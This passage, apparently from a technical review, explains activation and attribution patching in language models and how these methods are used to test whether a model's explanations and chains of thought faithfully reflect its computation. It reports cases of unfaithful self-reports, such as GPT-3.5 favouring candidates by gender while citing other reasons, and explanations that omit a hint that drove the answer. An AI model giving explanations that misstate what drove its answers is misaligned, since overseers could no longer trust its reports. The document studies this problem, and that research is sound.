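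$$\text{normalised recovery} = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{corrupted}}}{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

Wong and colleagues call this fraction "faithfulness", following common usage in this field. It has nothing to do with whether an explanation is faithful.

The scores can disagree sharply. Suppose a vocabulary has 52 tokens, and every token except A and B always has a logit of 0. The invented numbers below compare two patches in the corrupted run. Patch 1 removes the model's preference for A without raising B's logit. Patch 2 leaves A's logit unchanged and raises B's to its value in the clean run.

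| Run | $z_B$ | $z_A$ | $P(B)$ | $z_B - z_A$ | Recovery by probability | Recovery by log-probability | Recovery by logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 | 0 | 51.7% | 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Corrupted | 0 | 4 | 0.9% | −4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Patch 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.9% | 0 | 2% | 18% | **50%** |
| Patch 2 | 4 | 4 | 34.3% | 0 | 66% | 90% | **50%** |

The patches score equally well on logit difference, although the first only damaged the model. Nanda warns about this problem in *Attribution Patching*. If the two prompts are symmetric, setting all the logits to zero recovers half the logit difference. The experimenter can catch the error by looking at the two logits separately.

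Probability can also be a misleading score. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Two components that contribute equally can therefore get very different scores, and a modest contribution can look decisive if the model was already close to changing its answer.

Measuring probability can also hide components that work against the correct answer. GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the logit of "Mary" in sentences about John and Mary. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt by replacing words, the probability of "Mary" was only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Patching one of the two heads lowered it by 0.022, which fell short of their detection threshold of two standard deviations from the average head. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones,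 the probability fell to 0.0005, and they could no longer detect either head by probability, though they could still detect both by logit difference.

Both teams therefore prefer the logit difference, which is roughly linear in the residual stream and so approximately measures what each component adds. Unlike probability and log-probability, it is also unaffected by components that raise the logits of all the answer letters equally. Log-probability also barely rises once the model is nearly certain.

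Accuracy is a poor score for exploring, because a component can contribute a lot without changing the top answer. It is more useful for a final check that a set of components can produce the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several scores every time, since this takes little compute compared with running the model. These scores suit a one-token answer. For an explanation many tokens long, the scores have to be combined across tokens.

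A normalised recovery should come with the raw scores it was calculated from. If the logit difference is 0.2 in the clean run and 0.1 in the corrupted run, a patch that shifts it by 0.05 recovers 50%, but the model's score hardly differed between the two prompts.

### The part to patch

Heimersheim and Nanda advise patching large parts of the model first, then smaller ones. The usual starting point is the residual stream at one position, because the effects of patching it are easy to see, but those effects don't show which component supplied the information.

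The output of one MLP or attention layer is more specific, but restoring single layers had so little effect that Meng and colleagues restored windows of ten. Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of patching a window of MLP layers with the sum of the effects of patching each layer alone. In the original noise setting, windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sums. The layers in a window may have a joint effect that none has alone, and restoring them together also keeps corrupted information from passing through the window. A bright cell in such a plot therefore shows the effect of the whole window, and Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first.

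Patching single attention heads can show which positions information moves from and to. Individual neurons in an MLP layer are even smaller parts to patch.

Patching a component changes the input to every later component that reads from it. Path patching restricts the change to one receiver. To patch the path from head $u$ to a later head $v$, the experimenter recomputes $v$ using the clean output of $u$ and the corrupted values of everything else $v$ reads. The experimenter then inserts the new output of $v$ into the corrupted run, and the later layers compute as usual. Meng and colleagues ran a coarser test of the same kind when they froze MLP layers.

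Heimersheim and Nanda describe two cases that only path patching can tell apart. In the first, component $u$ affects the answer only through $v$. In the second, $u$ affects the answer directly, while $v$ takes $u$ as input and strengthens or weakens the result. Patching whole components gives the same result in both cases, but only the second has a direct path from $u$ to the answer. Whether the expert's line affects the answer directly or through the written reasoning is also a question about paths.

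**Directions.** To separate the things that a single state encodes, Wong and colleagues patched one direction within it, which they took from a probe. If $w$ is a vector of length 1 that points in this direction, and $r$ is the residual stream at the chosen position, the patched state is

$$r_{\text{patched}} = r_{\text{corrupted}} + \left(w^{\top} r_{\text{clean}} - w^{\top} r_{\text{corrupted}}\right) w.$$

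The patch gives the state its clean value along $w$ and leaves the rest unchanged. If restoring the whole state brings back the answer B but restoring only its value along the "recommended letter" direction does not, either something else in the state made the difference or the probe found the wrong direction.

### What exact patching costs

Each patch takes one forward pass (one run of the model over the prompt). GPT-2 XL has 25 heads and 6,400 MLP neurons in each of its 48 layers. One pair of 100-token prompts requires the following numbers of passes.

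| Part | Calculation | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| One head, at all positions together | 48 × 25 | 1,200 |
| Residual stream, or one direction in it, at one position | 48 × 100 | 4,800 |
| Output of one MLP layer at one position | 48 × 100 | 4,800 |
| One head at one position | 48 × 25 × 100 | 120,000 |
| Path from one head to a head in a later layer, at all positions together | 1,128 pairs of layers × 25 × 25 | 705,000 |
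| One neuron at one position | 48 × 6,400 × 100 | 30,720,000 |

These numbers are for a single pair of prompts, and averaging over 50 pairs multiplies them by 50. If the prompts first differ at token 81, a trace of the residual stream can skip the first 80 positions, which takes 20 × 48 = 960 passes instead of 4,800. Nanda also suggests saving passes by patching each head at all positions together, then testing single positions only for the heads that matter.

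Large models still have too many small parts to patch each one. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

### Estimating patches from gradients

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. The experimenter runs the model on both prompts and then makes a backward pass through the corrupted run. This is the calculation used in training to work out how a small change in each number inside a model would change a score. These rates of change form the gradient. If $a$ is the state of one component and $s$ the score, the estimated indirect effect is

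$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = \left(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}\right) \cdot \nabla_a s,$$

where the gradient $\nabla_a s$ comes from the corrupted run. The formula multiplies the size of the change by the slope at the starting point, as if the slope stayed the same all the way.

A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the whole calculation takes about as much as four. Nanda estimates that this reduces compute about 30,000-fold for single heads at single positions in GPT-2 XL. The method also extends to paths. Syed, Rager and Conmy used it in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* to estimate the importance of every connection between components from two forward passes and one backward pass.

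The estimate fails if the slope changes along the way. Suppose an attention weight follows the S-shaped curve $1/(1+e^{-x})$, and a patch moves $x$ from −4 to 2. The weight rises from 0.018 to 0.881, an increase of 0.863. The slope at −4 is only 0.0177, so the estimate is 6 × 0.0177 = 0.106, about an eighth of the true change. Kramár and colleagues found that the method missed important components because attention weights flatten in this way. They found that it also missed components whose direct effect on the output nearly cancelled their effect through later layers, because a small error in either effect could then make the estimate far too small.

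In practice, the size of the errors depends on the task. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared estimates with exact patches in models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was 15% to 22% of the range of true effects on sentences like the one about John and Mary, and 42% to 69% on factual recall. The tasks also used different comparison prompts, with swapped names in the first and a random token in the second, so recall itself may not explain the whole gap.

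In one example, a GPT-2 head known to detect repeated words ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by the estimate, so anyone who checked only the estimate's top 20 would have missed it.

Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds to a patch, and not to the patched component itself. They propose a warning score that compares the estimate with the first term it leaves out:

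$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\left|\delta^{\top} H \delta\right|}{2\left|\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}\right|}, \qquad \delta = a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}},$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the score, which measure how quickly the slope changes. If $\tilde{R}$ is near 1, the error may be as large as the estimate. In a test on a 410-million-parameter model, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that bad. For the head that detects repeated words, the score was 1.32.

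Adding the missing term, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H\delta$, to the estimate often helps. When Zhang and Wang split the correction into five steps, the error for GPT-2 on sentences about names fell from 18% to 3%. For factual recall in Llama 3.1 8B, the error fell only from 53% to 49%, so a corrected estimate can't replace exact patching there.

Exact patches can also correct the estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a single prompt, many estimates err in the same direction. They patch a small sample exactly and shift the remaining estimates by the sample's median error. On a 9-billion-parameter model, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch the largest estimates exactly. Errors also recur from prompt to prompt, and a correction learned from earlier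 prompts removed 75% to 79% of the error in average effects on factual recall. They project that this correction would need a few thousand prompts to save as much computing time as it takes to learn, more than someone investigating a single explanation is likely to run.

The procedure of Kramár and colleagues is enough for most purposes. They rank the components by estimated effect, then patch the top ones to measure their actual effects and remove any that only seemed important. To look for important components the ranking missed, they patch random groups of the remaining ones and calculate how large a missed effect could still be.

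The method is unsuitable for the residual stream. Nanda found that its estimates were poor there but good for the outputs of attention heads, probably because replacing a whole state is too large a change for a linear approximation. There is also less reason to approximate the residual stream, because tracing it exactly takes less compute than tracing attention heads exactly.

### Controls to run every time

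- **The same run.** Copy a state back into the run it came from. The output should not change at all, and if it does, there is a bug in the code.
- **Random positions.** Patch the same number of states in the same layers, at random positions between the first altered word and the answer. The chosen states should have a clearly larger effect. Positions before the altered word would make this test too easy, because patching them, as Yeo and colleagues note, is pointless.
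- **Unrelated donor prompts.** Copy the state from a prompt of the same length on another subject, in which nobody recommends an option. If this moves the score towards B about as much as the clean state does, the patch probably works by disrupting the preference for A, like Patch 1 in the invented example.
- **Positions after the answer.** Patch states that come after the answer letter. The model cannot attend to later positions, so the score of the letter should stay exactly the same. An explanation that follows the answer may change, because the model can read those states while writing it.

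## Comparing what the answer and the explanation each depend on

The traces so far had a single token as output, such as "Seattle" or the letter B, but an experimenter can also trace an explanation by measuring how patching a state changes the probability of the explanation's words. Suppose the model answers B to the question about gallium and indium, then explains, "Indium melts sooner." If a post-hoc explanation correctly describes what produced the answer, the explanation and the answer should depend on much the same internal states. Yeo and colleagues turned this expectation into a score called Causal Faithfulness.

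### How to calculate Causal Faithfulness

1. Have the model answer the question and then explain its answer. Keep both texts.
2. Replace words in the question so that a different answer becomes correct. This is the corrupted prompt.
3. Trace the answer, restoring the question's clean states one at a time, at every layer and every position from the first replaced word onwards.
4. Trace the explanation with the same patches. Record the change in the probability of each of its tokens, then average over the tokens.
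5. Compare the two grids by their cosine similarity, which measures how alike their patterns are.

Let $a$ be the answer and $e_1,\dots,e_M$ the tokens of the explanation. As before, $P_*$ and $P_{*,x_i^{\ell}}$ are probabilities in the corrupted and patched runs. The two grids are

$$C^{a}_{i,\ell}=P_{*,x_i^{\ell}}(a)-P_*(a),\qquad C^{e}_{i,\ell}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left[P_{*,x_i^{\ell}}(e_j)-P_*(e_j)\right],$$

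and the score is

$$\mathrm{CaF}=\frac{\sum_{i,\ell}C^{a}_{i,\ell}\,C^{e}_{i,\ell}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,\ell}\left(C^{a}_{i,\ell}\right)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,\ell}\left(C^{e}_{i,\ell}\right)^2}}.$$

It is 1 if the grids have the same pattern, 0 if their patterns are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

In the following invented example, the expert recommends B in the clean prompt and A in the corrupted one. The grid covers two positions and the first three layers of a larger model.

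| State restored | Effect on | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "B" in the expert's line | answer | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| "Answer" near the end of the prompt | answer | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| "B" in the expert's line | explanation | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| "Answer" near the end of the prompt | explanation | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Each effect on the explanation is an average over its three tokens. For instance, restoring the expert's "B" after layer 1 might raise the probability of "Indium" by 0.12 and leave "melts" and "sooner" unchanged, which gives 0.12/3 = 0.04. Multiplying matching cells and adding up the products gives

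$$\frac{0.016+0.012+0.001+0+0.001+0.003}{0.60\times 0.06}=\frac{0.033}{0.036}=0.92.$$

The explanation scores 0.92 without mentioning the expert, although the expert's recommendation is the only difference between the prompts. The recommendation made both the answer B and an argument for indium more likely. An honest explanation that cited the expert could get the same score.

### Results for six models

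Yeo and colleagues tested base and chat versions of Google's Gemma-2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They used 100 examples from each of three datasets and averaged the results over three random seeds. CoS-E consists of commonsense questions with five options. In e-SNLI, the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and in ComVE, whether a statement such as "Basketball is played with the feet" goes against common sense. The researchers corrupted the prompts by replacing words, such as "Basketball" with "Soccer" in this example, instead of adding noise.

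The scores below are multiplied by 100.

| Model | Accuracy on ComVE | CaF on ComVE | CaF on CoS-E | CaF on e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 52% | −6 | 13 | 8 |
| 2B-chat | 69% | 44 | 25 | 11 |
| 9B | 68% | 24 | 18 | 26 |
| 9B-chat | 91% | 40 | 39 | 41 |
| 27B | 86% | 39 | 34 | 34 |
| 27B-chat | 95% | 51 | 37 | 39 |

The chat version scored higher than the base version in all nine comparisons, and Yeo and colleagues conclude that the additional training of chat models tends to make explanations more faithful. However, the difference may partly come from the prompts, which included three worked examples for the base models and none for the chat models. The 2B base model also performed close to chance on ComVE. If its answers hardly depended on the statement, its explanations had little to match, and a score near zero may reflect inability to do the task more than unfaithful explanations.

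Yeo and colleagues also report that scores rise with model size and accuracy. This holds only partly among the chat models, since the 27B model scored higher than the 9B model on ComVE but slightly lower on the other two datasets.

They also computed the score after summing each grid over layers, which leaves one effect per position, and after summing it over positions, which leaves one effect per layer. The score was higher by position than by layer in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. The answers and explanations were therefore more similar in which words they depended on than in which layers they depended on.

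Yeo and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the plausibility of explanations on six criteria, such as clarity and level of detail. On e-SNLI and ComVE, models with more plausible explanations tended to have higher Causal Faithfulness, though Yeo and colleagues advise caution because the sample was small. The correlation is also weak evidence that the score is valid, because larger and better-trained models could do better on both measures for unrelated reasons. One criterion was whether the explanation accurately reflected the model's decision-making, which GPT-4o could not determine from the text.

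### Patching effects and Shapley values

Causal Faithfulness builds on an earlier measure called CC-SHAP, which compares the answer and the explanation by the Shapley values of the input tokens. A token's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the output across all combinations of the other tokens. Suppose a model labels the basketball statement illogical with probability 0.2 if "Basketball" and "feet" are both hidden, 0.3 if only "Basketball" is visible, 0.5 if only "feet" is visible, and 0.9 if both are visible. "Basketball" adds 0.1 on its own and 0.4 alongside "feet", so its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. The Shapley value of "feet" is the average of 0.3 and 0.6, or 0.45.

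Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) introduced CC-SHAP in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*. They argued that existing faithfulness tests measure self-consistency, or whether a model's outputs agree with one another, rather than faithfulness to the model's inner workings. Causal Faithfulness partly addresses this criticism because it patches internal states. But it still compares what the answer and the explanation each depend on, and doesn't check the explanation's content against the model's computation.

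Yeo and colleagues object to Shapley values because hiding arbitrary combinations of words produces inputs unlike anything the model saw in training. They tested patching and Shapley values on ComVE with the 2B chat model, checking whether the words that differ between the logical and illogical statements got a higher average score than the other words. Patching passed this check for both statements in nearly 95% of cases, compared with about half for Shapley values.

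The test favours patching. A trace measures the effect of undoing a replacement, so it should show large effects at the replaced words. Shapley values measure the effect of including a word rather than leaving it out, and a word could matter in one sense but not the other.

Faithfulness scores depend heavily on the method used. On ComVE, the 2B base model scored 82 on CC-SHAP and −6 on Causal Faithfulness. On CoS-E, CC-SHAP fell from 89 for the 9B chat model to 15 for the 27B chat model, while Causal Faithfulness fell only from 39 to 37. The two measures can't both reliably measure how faithful these models' explanations are.

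*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar disagreement on a much larger scale. The researchers collected over 85,000 answers from two Llama models, with five explanations for each, and measured the importance of the input words in two ways. One method, LIME, hides random sets of words and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The other adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. They ranked the five explanations by each method. The top-ranked explanation was the same about 20% of the time, and the top threes overlapped by about 60%. Two random rankings of five items would produce the same figures on average, though the researchers call this moderate agreement.

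They also questioned the use of cosine similarity. For one Llama model on commonsense questions, the average cosine was 0.077 for the worst of the five explanations and 0.087 for the best. With a rank correlation, which compares only the order of importance, the gap was much wider, from 0.051 to 0.318. A wider gap makes explanations easier to rank, but it doesn't show that the ranking is right, because the measure itself determined which explanations counted as best and worst.

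### A false explanation that scores 0.74

The appendix to the preprint by Yeo and colleagues includes a false explanation that received a high score. They gave the 2B chat model a sentence about two girls decorating a Christmas tree "in a room with blue curtains" and asked whether it follows that the girls are in a room with red curtains. The model correctly answered No. It explained that the sentence gives information about the girls and the tree, but "not about the curtains' color".

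This explanation scored 0.74, although the model averaged 0.11 on this dataset. The 27B base model gave a correct reason for the same answer, that the curtains were blue and not red, and scored 0.73.

The trace is evidence that the model did not overlook the colour. If it had, the explanation would have accurately reported a faulty computation, which could justify the high score. The corrupted prompt differed from the clean one only in having "red" in place of "blue", so if the model had overlooked the colour, neither this change nor restoring "blue" would have affected its answer. Yeo and colleagues report that the answer depended on "blue" and on the words "red curtains" in the second sentence. They don't give the size of these effects, so the dependence may have been weak, but even a weak dependence contradicts the stated reason.

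The score is high because the explanation depended on the same words as the answer. A trace shows that changing "blue" would change the probability of the explanation, but it doesn't show what the explanation says about the curtains. A model may need the word "blue" to report the colour, to misstate it or to deny that the sentence mentions it.

The grids also leave out the answer itself, which is an important influence on any post-hoc explanation. They cover only positions in the question, but the model can read the answer it has just given and argue for it. An explanation may depend almost entirely on the answer letter and still get a high score based on its slight dependence on the question.

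Averaging a state's effect over the words of an explanation can hide that effect. If restoring the state raises the probability of one word by 0.12 and lowers that of another by 0.12, the average is zero, as if the state had no effect. Averaging also gives "the" as much weight as the word that gives the reason.

**Cosine similarity doesn't measure the size of effects.** If all the effects on the explanation in the invented grid were divided by 100, the score would still be 0.92. The score therefore can't distinguish an explanation that depends strongly on the question from one that hardly depends on it. The same problem arises with the answer. If the expert's hint has settled the answer, changing "lower" to "higher" produces a grid of only tiny effects on the answer, but their pattern counts as much towards the score as a pattern of large effects would.

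Cosine similarity shows when every sign is reversed, but it can hide differences in a few cells. If restoring "Answer" after layer 3 lowered the average probability of the explanation's words by 0.01 instead of raising it, the score would still be 0.75. Reporting the raw effects as well, separately for the words that state the reason, helps reveal such differences.

### Which baseline the score needs

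Any remark about the curtains might depend on the word "blue", so it is hard to say whether 0.74 is a high score. To find out, an experimenter could insert other explanations after the same question and answer and compute their scores in the same model. One should come from an unrelated question, and another should be deliberately false but use the same words, such as "the sentence says the curtains are red, not blue". If the false explanation scores about as high as a true one, the score reflects the explanation's topic rather than whether its reason is true. Yeo and colleagues report no such baseline.

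Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, developed a test of this kind for other measures. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they make one copy of a model treat her as a researcher and another treat her as a lawyer, usually by stating the new fact in the prompt. Both copies should answer No, but for different reasons. The explanation that she is a researcher is then faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. For $N$ pairs of a faithful explanation $u_k$ and an unfaithful one $v_k$, they calculate how often a measure $F$ prefers the faithful one:

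$$D(F)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[F(u_k)>F(v_k)\right].$$

Each term in the sum is 1 if the faithful explanation scores higher and 0 otherwise, so random scores would give about 0.5. In the preprint, CC-SHAP for post-hoc explanations scored between 0.47 and 0.56 on three of the four tasks for both models tested. On the fourth task, which used analogies, it scored 0.35 for one model and 0.90 for the other. These two scores are weak evidence about the measure, because a separate check suggested that the changes to the models' knowledge had often failed. Zaman and Srivastava's conclusion is milder in the published version, which reports that performance varies across tasks and models.

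They did not test Causal Faithfulness. Since it shares CC-SHAP's basic design, it needs the same test before anyone uses it to certify an explanation.

### Checking what the explanation says

A measure that uses the explanation's content can catch errors that comparing grids misses. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) compared the parts of a question that explanations present as influential with the parts that changed the answer. In one example, they asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was more qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped only the candidates' genders, it again preferred the woman, now the other candidate, in 70% of trials. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

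One method uses a second language model to rewrite a question, changing the value of one concept at a time, such as gender or age. The concept's causal effect is the average change in the distribution of answers. Its "explanation-implied effect" is how often the explanations present it as influential. The faithfulness score for the question is the correlation between the two effects across all its concepts.

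In the curtains example, this method should flag the false explanation if changing the colour changes the answer, because according to the explanation the sentence gives no colour. Unlike a trace, the method doesn't show where in the model the colour had its effect. It also depends on the second language model to change one concept at a time and to judge correctly what an explanation implies. The content check tests whether the explanation names the right influence, and a trace complements it by finding the states through which that influence acts.

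### Writing explanations from a trace

A researcher can also start with a trace and write an explanation from its results, rather than judge an explanation that a model has already written. Mahale (2026) tried this on GPT-2 small in *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations*, using 50 of the familiar sentences about John and Mary. He patched each attention head, selected the six with the largest average effects, and generated explanations from these results with fixed templates and with a language model. In one explanation, GPT-2 predicts "Mary" because one head gives Mary 66.5% of its attention and John only 7.0%.

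Mahale evaluated the six heads on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Sufficiency is the sum of their contributions divided by the logit difference in the clean run. Comprehensiveness is the share of that difference that disappears when he removes the heads.

| Heads cited | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six heads found by patching | 100.0% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
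| Six random heads | 46.7% | 28.8% | 35.6% |

Mahale attributes the low comprehensiveness to backup mechanisms that take over when he removes the heads. Such self-repair is plausible, but it doesn't explain why removing six random heads did slightly more damage. The combined scores are almost identical, so by this measure an explanation that cites random heads is about as faithful as one based on the trace.

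The perfect sufficiency score is also less impressive than it sounds. In the patching results, the six heads account for 61.4% of the gap between the clean logit difference of 3.36 and the corrupted one of −3.53, or about 4.2. The sufficiency score is calculated by dividing by 3.36, which is smaller. If Mahale measured contributions the same way and capped the score at 100%, heads with a smaller combined effect could also have scored 100%.

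The explanations written by a language model scored 99% for quality, compared with 60% for the templates. But the score only measures whether an explanation cites specific heads, gives attention percentages, and names the prediction and both people, not whether the cited heads caused the answer. Mahale used the same six heads for every sentence, and in 82% of the cases he classed as failures, a head outside this list was among the top contributors. An explanation can therefore include real measurements and still give the wrong cause for the model's answer.

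### Training models to predict their own traces

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used patching results as training data. They patched Qwen3-8B on pairs of factual prompts, such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether its answer changed and what it changed to. They trained a copy of the model to predict these results. The copy received the prompt, the position and layers of the patch, and the inserted state, which took the place of a word in its input. About half of the patches changed the answer, so always predicting "no change" would be wrong about half the time.

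On new cases, the trained copy of Qwen got the whole result right 64.0% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same data about Qwen, reached 54.1%, and Qwen without this training reached only 5.0%. When the researchers traced Llama instead, Llama predicted the results better than Qwen did. They call this advantage "privileged access", meaning a model can learn to explain its own computations more accurately than another model can.

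However, the copy may not have learned to read the inserted state. When Li and colleagues trained it without that state, it still got 59.9% of its predictions right. Most of its success must therefore come from the prompt and the location of the patch, perhaps because the copy can predict the original model's response. Its predictions may still be useful, but they are not direct observations of the state.

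Li and colleagues added a hint such as "Hint: The answer is B" to multiple-choice questions, then trained a copy of Qwen to predict how the original model's answer would change without the hint. The copy was right in 83.4% of cases, compared with 58.1% for Llama trained on the same data. Before training, Qwen was right in only 8.9% of cases. It predicted a change in only 8.6%, although the hint had altered the answer in about half.

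These results suggest that training can teach a model to report an influence it would otherwise leave out. But here the copy answered a fixed question about one form of hint, which is easier than mentioning an expert's influence unprompted in an ordinary explanation. The copy also describes the original model, and training may have changed the copy's own computations. Li and colleagues recommend always checking such self-reports with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

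## Testing whether the answer depends on the written reasoning steps

A chain of thought can be one of the answer's causes, unlike a post-hoc explanation. Suppose the model reads the question about gallium and indium, with the expert recommending B, and writes "Indium melts at 20 °C and gallium at 30 °C" before it answers B. The figure for indium is wrong (it should be about 157 °C), but the model may still have used it to reach the answer. The comparison is a mediating step if the answer depends on the model's internal representation of it. If the model instead took B directly from the expert's recommendation, the answer did not depend on the written reasoning.

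### Changing the written words

In a text-editing test, an experimenter changes the written reasoning, has the model continue from the changed text, and checks whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 by cutting chains of thought short or corrupting them. In the example, the experimenter would replace "20" with "157" and let the model answer again.

If the model now answers A, the edited comparison affected its answer, but that doesn't prove that the original comparison produced the original answer. The expert's line and the comparison both favoured B before the edit. They now conflict, and the model may process conflicting evidence differently. It may also respond to the inconsistency by working out the question again. If the model still answers B, it may never have used the comparison, or it may have relied on the comparison until the edit made it contradict the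 expert's line.

The results are easier to score if the reasoning fully determines the answer. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on four such tasks. In one, the model grades a student's chemistry answer by marking each rubric item true or false, and the marks determine the grade. If the researchers flip a mark, exactly one new grade is correct. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that two patching studies also examined.

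| Task | What the model writes first | Edit | Answer fits the model's own reasoning | Answer fits the edited reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | Rubric marks | Flip marks | 92% | 74% |
| Checking claims | Answers to yes/no sub-questions | Flip answers | 84% | 78% |
| Checking statements against a table | A query over the table | Change columns or operators | 29% | 59% |
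| Predicting a program's output | The value of each variable, step by step | Change one value | 48% | 22% |

The same model followed 78% of the edits on one task and 22% on another, so a single score can't describe how far it depends on its reasoning. On the program task, the largest Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, gave outputs that fitted its own steps in 74% of cases but followed only 17% of the edits. Somov and colleagues suggest that models with stronger coding ability may compute the output directly from the program, which is still in the prompt. But an edited value also contradicts the program, so a model that had used its original steps might detect the contradiction and recompute. Its results would then look the same as those of a model that had never used its steps.

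Somov and colleagues tested edits in both directions and found that, in most cases, models followed an introduced error more often than a correction. If models ignored edits only because they detected errors in them, they should have followed corrections more often. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers could correct only reasoning that the model had got wrong, and those cases were probably harder to begin with.

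A model can also use the edited reasoning but fail to reach the answer it implies, for instance by adding up the marks incorrectly. When the researchers gave the models an external tool to derive the answer from the reasoning, most of the failures to follow edits disappeared. This suggests that errors in the last calculation caused many of them. But the tool also made it harder for a model to answer straight from the question, so the improvement doesn't show how much the models had relied on the reasoning when they didn't have the tool.

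### Replacing the states behind a step

Patching leaves the written words unchanged. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) designed a test in which every patch has a predicted result. Their questions require a model to look up two to six facts ("hops") in a row. All the names are invented words, so the model can't know the answers from its training. The following two-hop question, also invented, asks for the sor of the mip of Dovan.

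| | Clean run | Counterfactual run |
|---|---|---|
| Fact that differs | The mip of Dovan is Tellik | The mip of Dovan is Kesto |
| Facts in both prompts | The sor of Tellik is Brune; the sor of Kesto is Wendal | The same |
| Step 1 | Tellik | Kesto |
| Step 2 | Brune | Wendal |
| Answer | Brune | Wendal |

To test step 1, the experimenter proceeds as follows:

1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and record the residual stream after one layer at the tokens of "Kesto" in step 1.
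2. Run the model on the clean prompt, together with the reasoning it wrote there, up to the end of "Tellik" in step 1.
3. Overwrite the states at "Tellik" with the recorded states from "Kesto", after the same layer.
4. Let the model write the rest, always picking the most probable token.
5. Count a success only if the final answer is "Wendal".

The clean text still reads "Tellik", and nothing in the clean prompt connects Dovan with Kesto, so a patch that merely disrupts the model would be unlikely to produce "Wendal". Many patching studies instead count any loss of confidence in the original answer, which can result from damage as well as from changed information. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane call a step that passes their test "causally load-bearing".

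Because the model writes every step after the patch itself, a patch at an early step usually has to change the answer through those later steps. The patched state leads the model to write "Wendal" as step 2, and the answer then repeats it. At the last step, the patch tests only whether the model copies its answer from that step. Last steps make up half of all steps in two-hop questions and a sixth in six-hop questions. The results combine all steps, so they don't show whether early steps pass as often as last ones.

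The researchers wrote 50 questions for each number of hops, 250 in all. They kept only the runs in which the model answered correctly and in the exact format, which left 224 for Qwen3-4B and 120 for Qwen3-1.7B. The main results for Qwen3-4B come from patches after layer 8 of 36.

| Intervention | Answer switches to the predicted one |
|---|---|
| Patch the states at the written step | 76.9% |
| Put the same states at a random position outside the step | 11.3% |
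| Patch the changed fact in the prompt, then let the model write all its reasoning | 83% |
| Patch after the model has given its answer | 0% |
| Edit the word in the written step | 88.2% |

In another control, the researchers inserted a name that came from a different question and did not appear in the prompt. The model gave that name as its answer in 1% to 15% of cases, so the patches did not usually work by giving the model a word to repeat.

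Patches in early and middle layers worked best, with a rate of 78.3% after layer 4. By layer 20 the effect had disappeared. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane take this to mean that a step's content moves to later tokens from the early and middle layers at its position, after which the states in higher layers there no longer matter. An experimenter who patched only the upper half of this model would wrongly conclude that its answer did not depend on the written steps.

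### Where the 11.4-point gap comes from

Text editing switched the answer more often than patching did. To compare the two fairly, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane matched 851 cases in which they had applied both interventions to the same step. In 111 of these, only the text edit produced the predicted answer, and in 14, only the patch did. The gap is therefore

$$\frac{111-14}{851}=\frac{97}{851}=11.4\text{ percentage points}.$$

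The patch succeeded in 76.9% of the 851 cases, or 654, which makes it possible to fill in the other two cells.

| | Patch succeeds | Patch fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Text edit succeeds** | 640 | 111 |
| **Text edit fails** | 14 | 86 |

Several of the cases come from different steps of the same question, so they are not fully independent, but a split of 111 to 14 is still too lopsided to be due to chance.

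Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much answers depend on the reasoning, and they advise treating its scores as upper bounds. Their own control gives a reason to doubt this. The model can't answer correctly without the facts in the prompt, because all the names are invented, yet patching such a fact produced the predicted answer in only 83% of cases. This kind of patch therefore misses some real dependence. The rate for written steps was 76.9%, which is about 93% of that 83% ceiling (the researchers put it at about 96%). If patches at written steps fail for technical reasons as often as patches at facts do, text editing may not have overstated the dependence.

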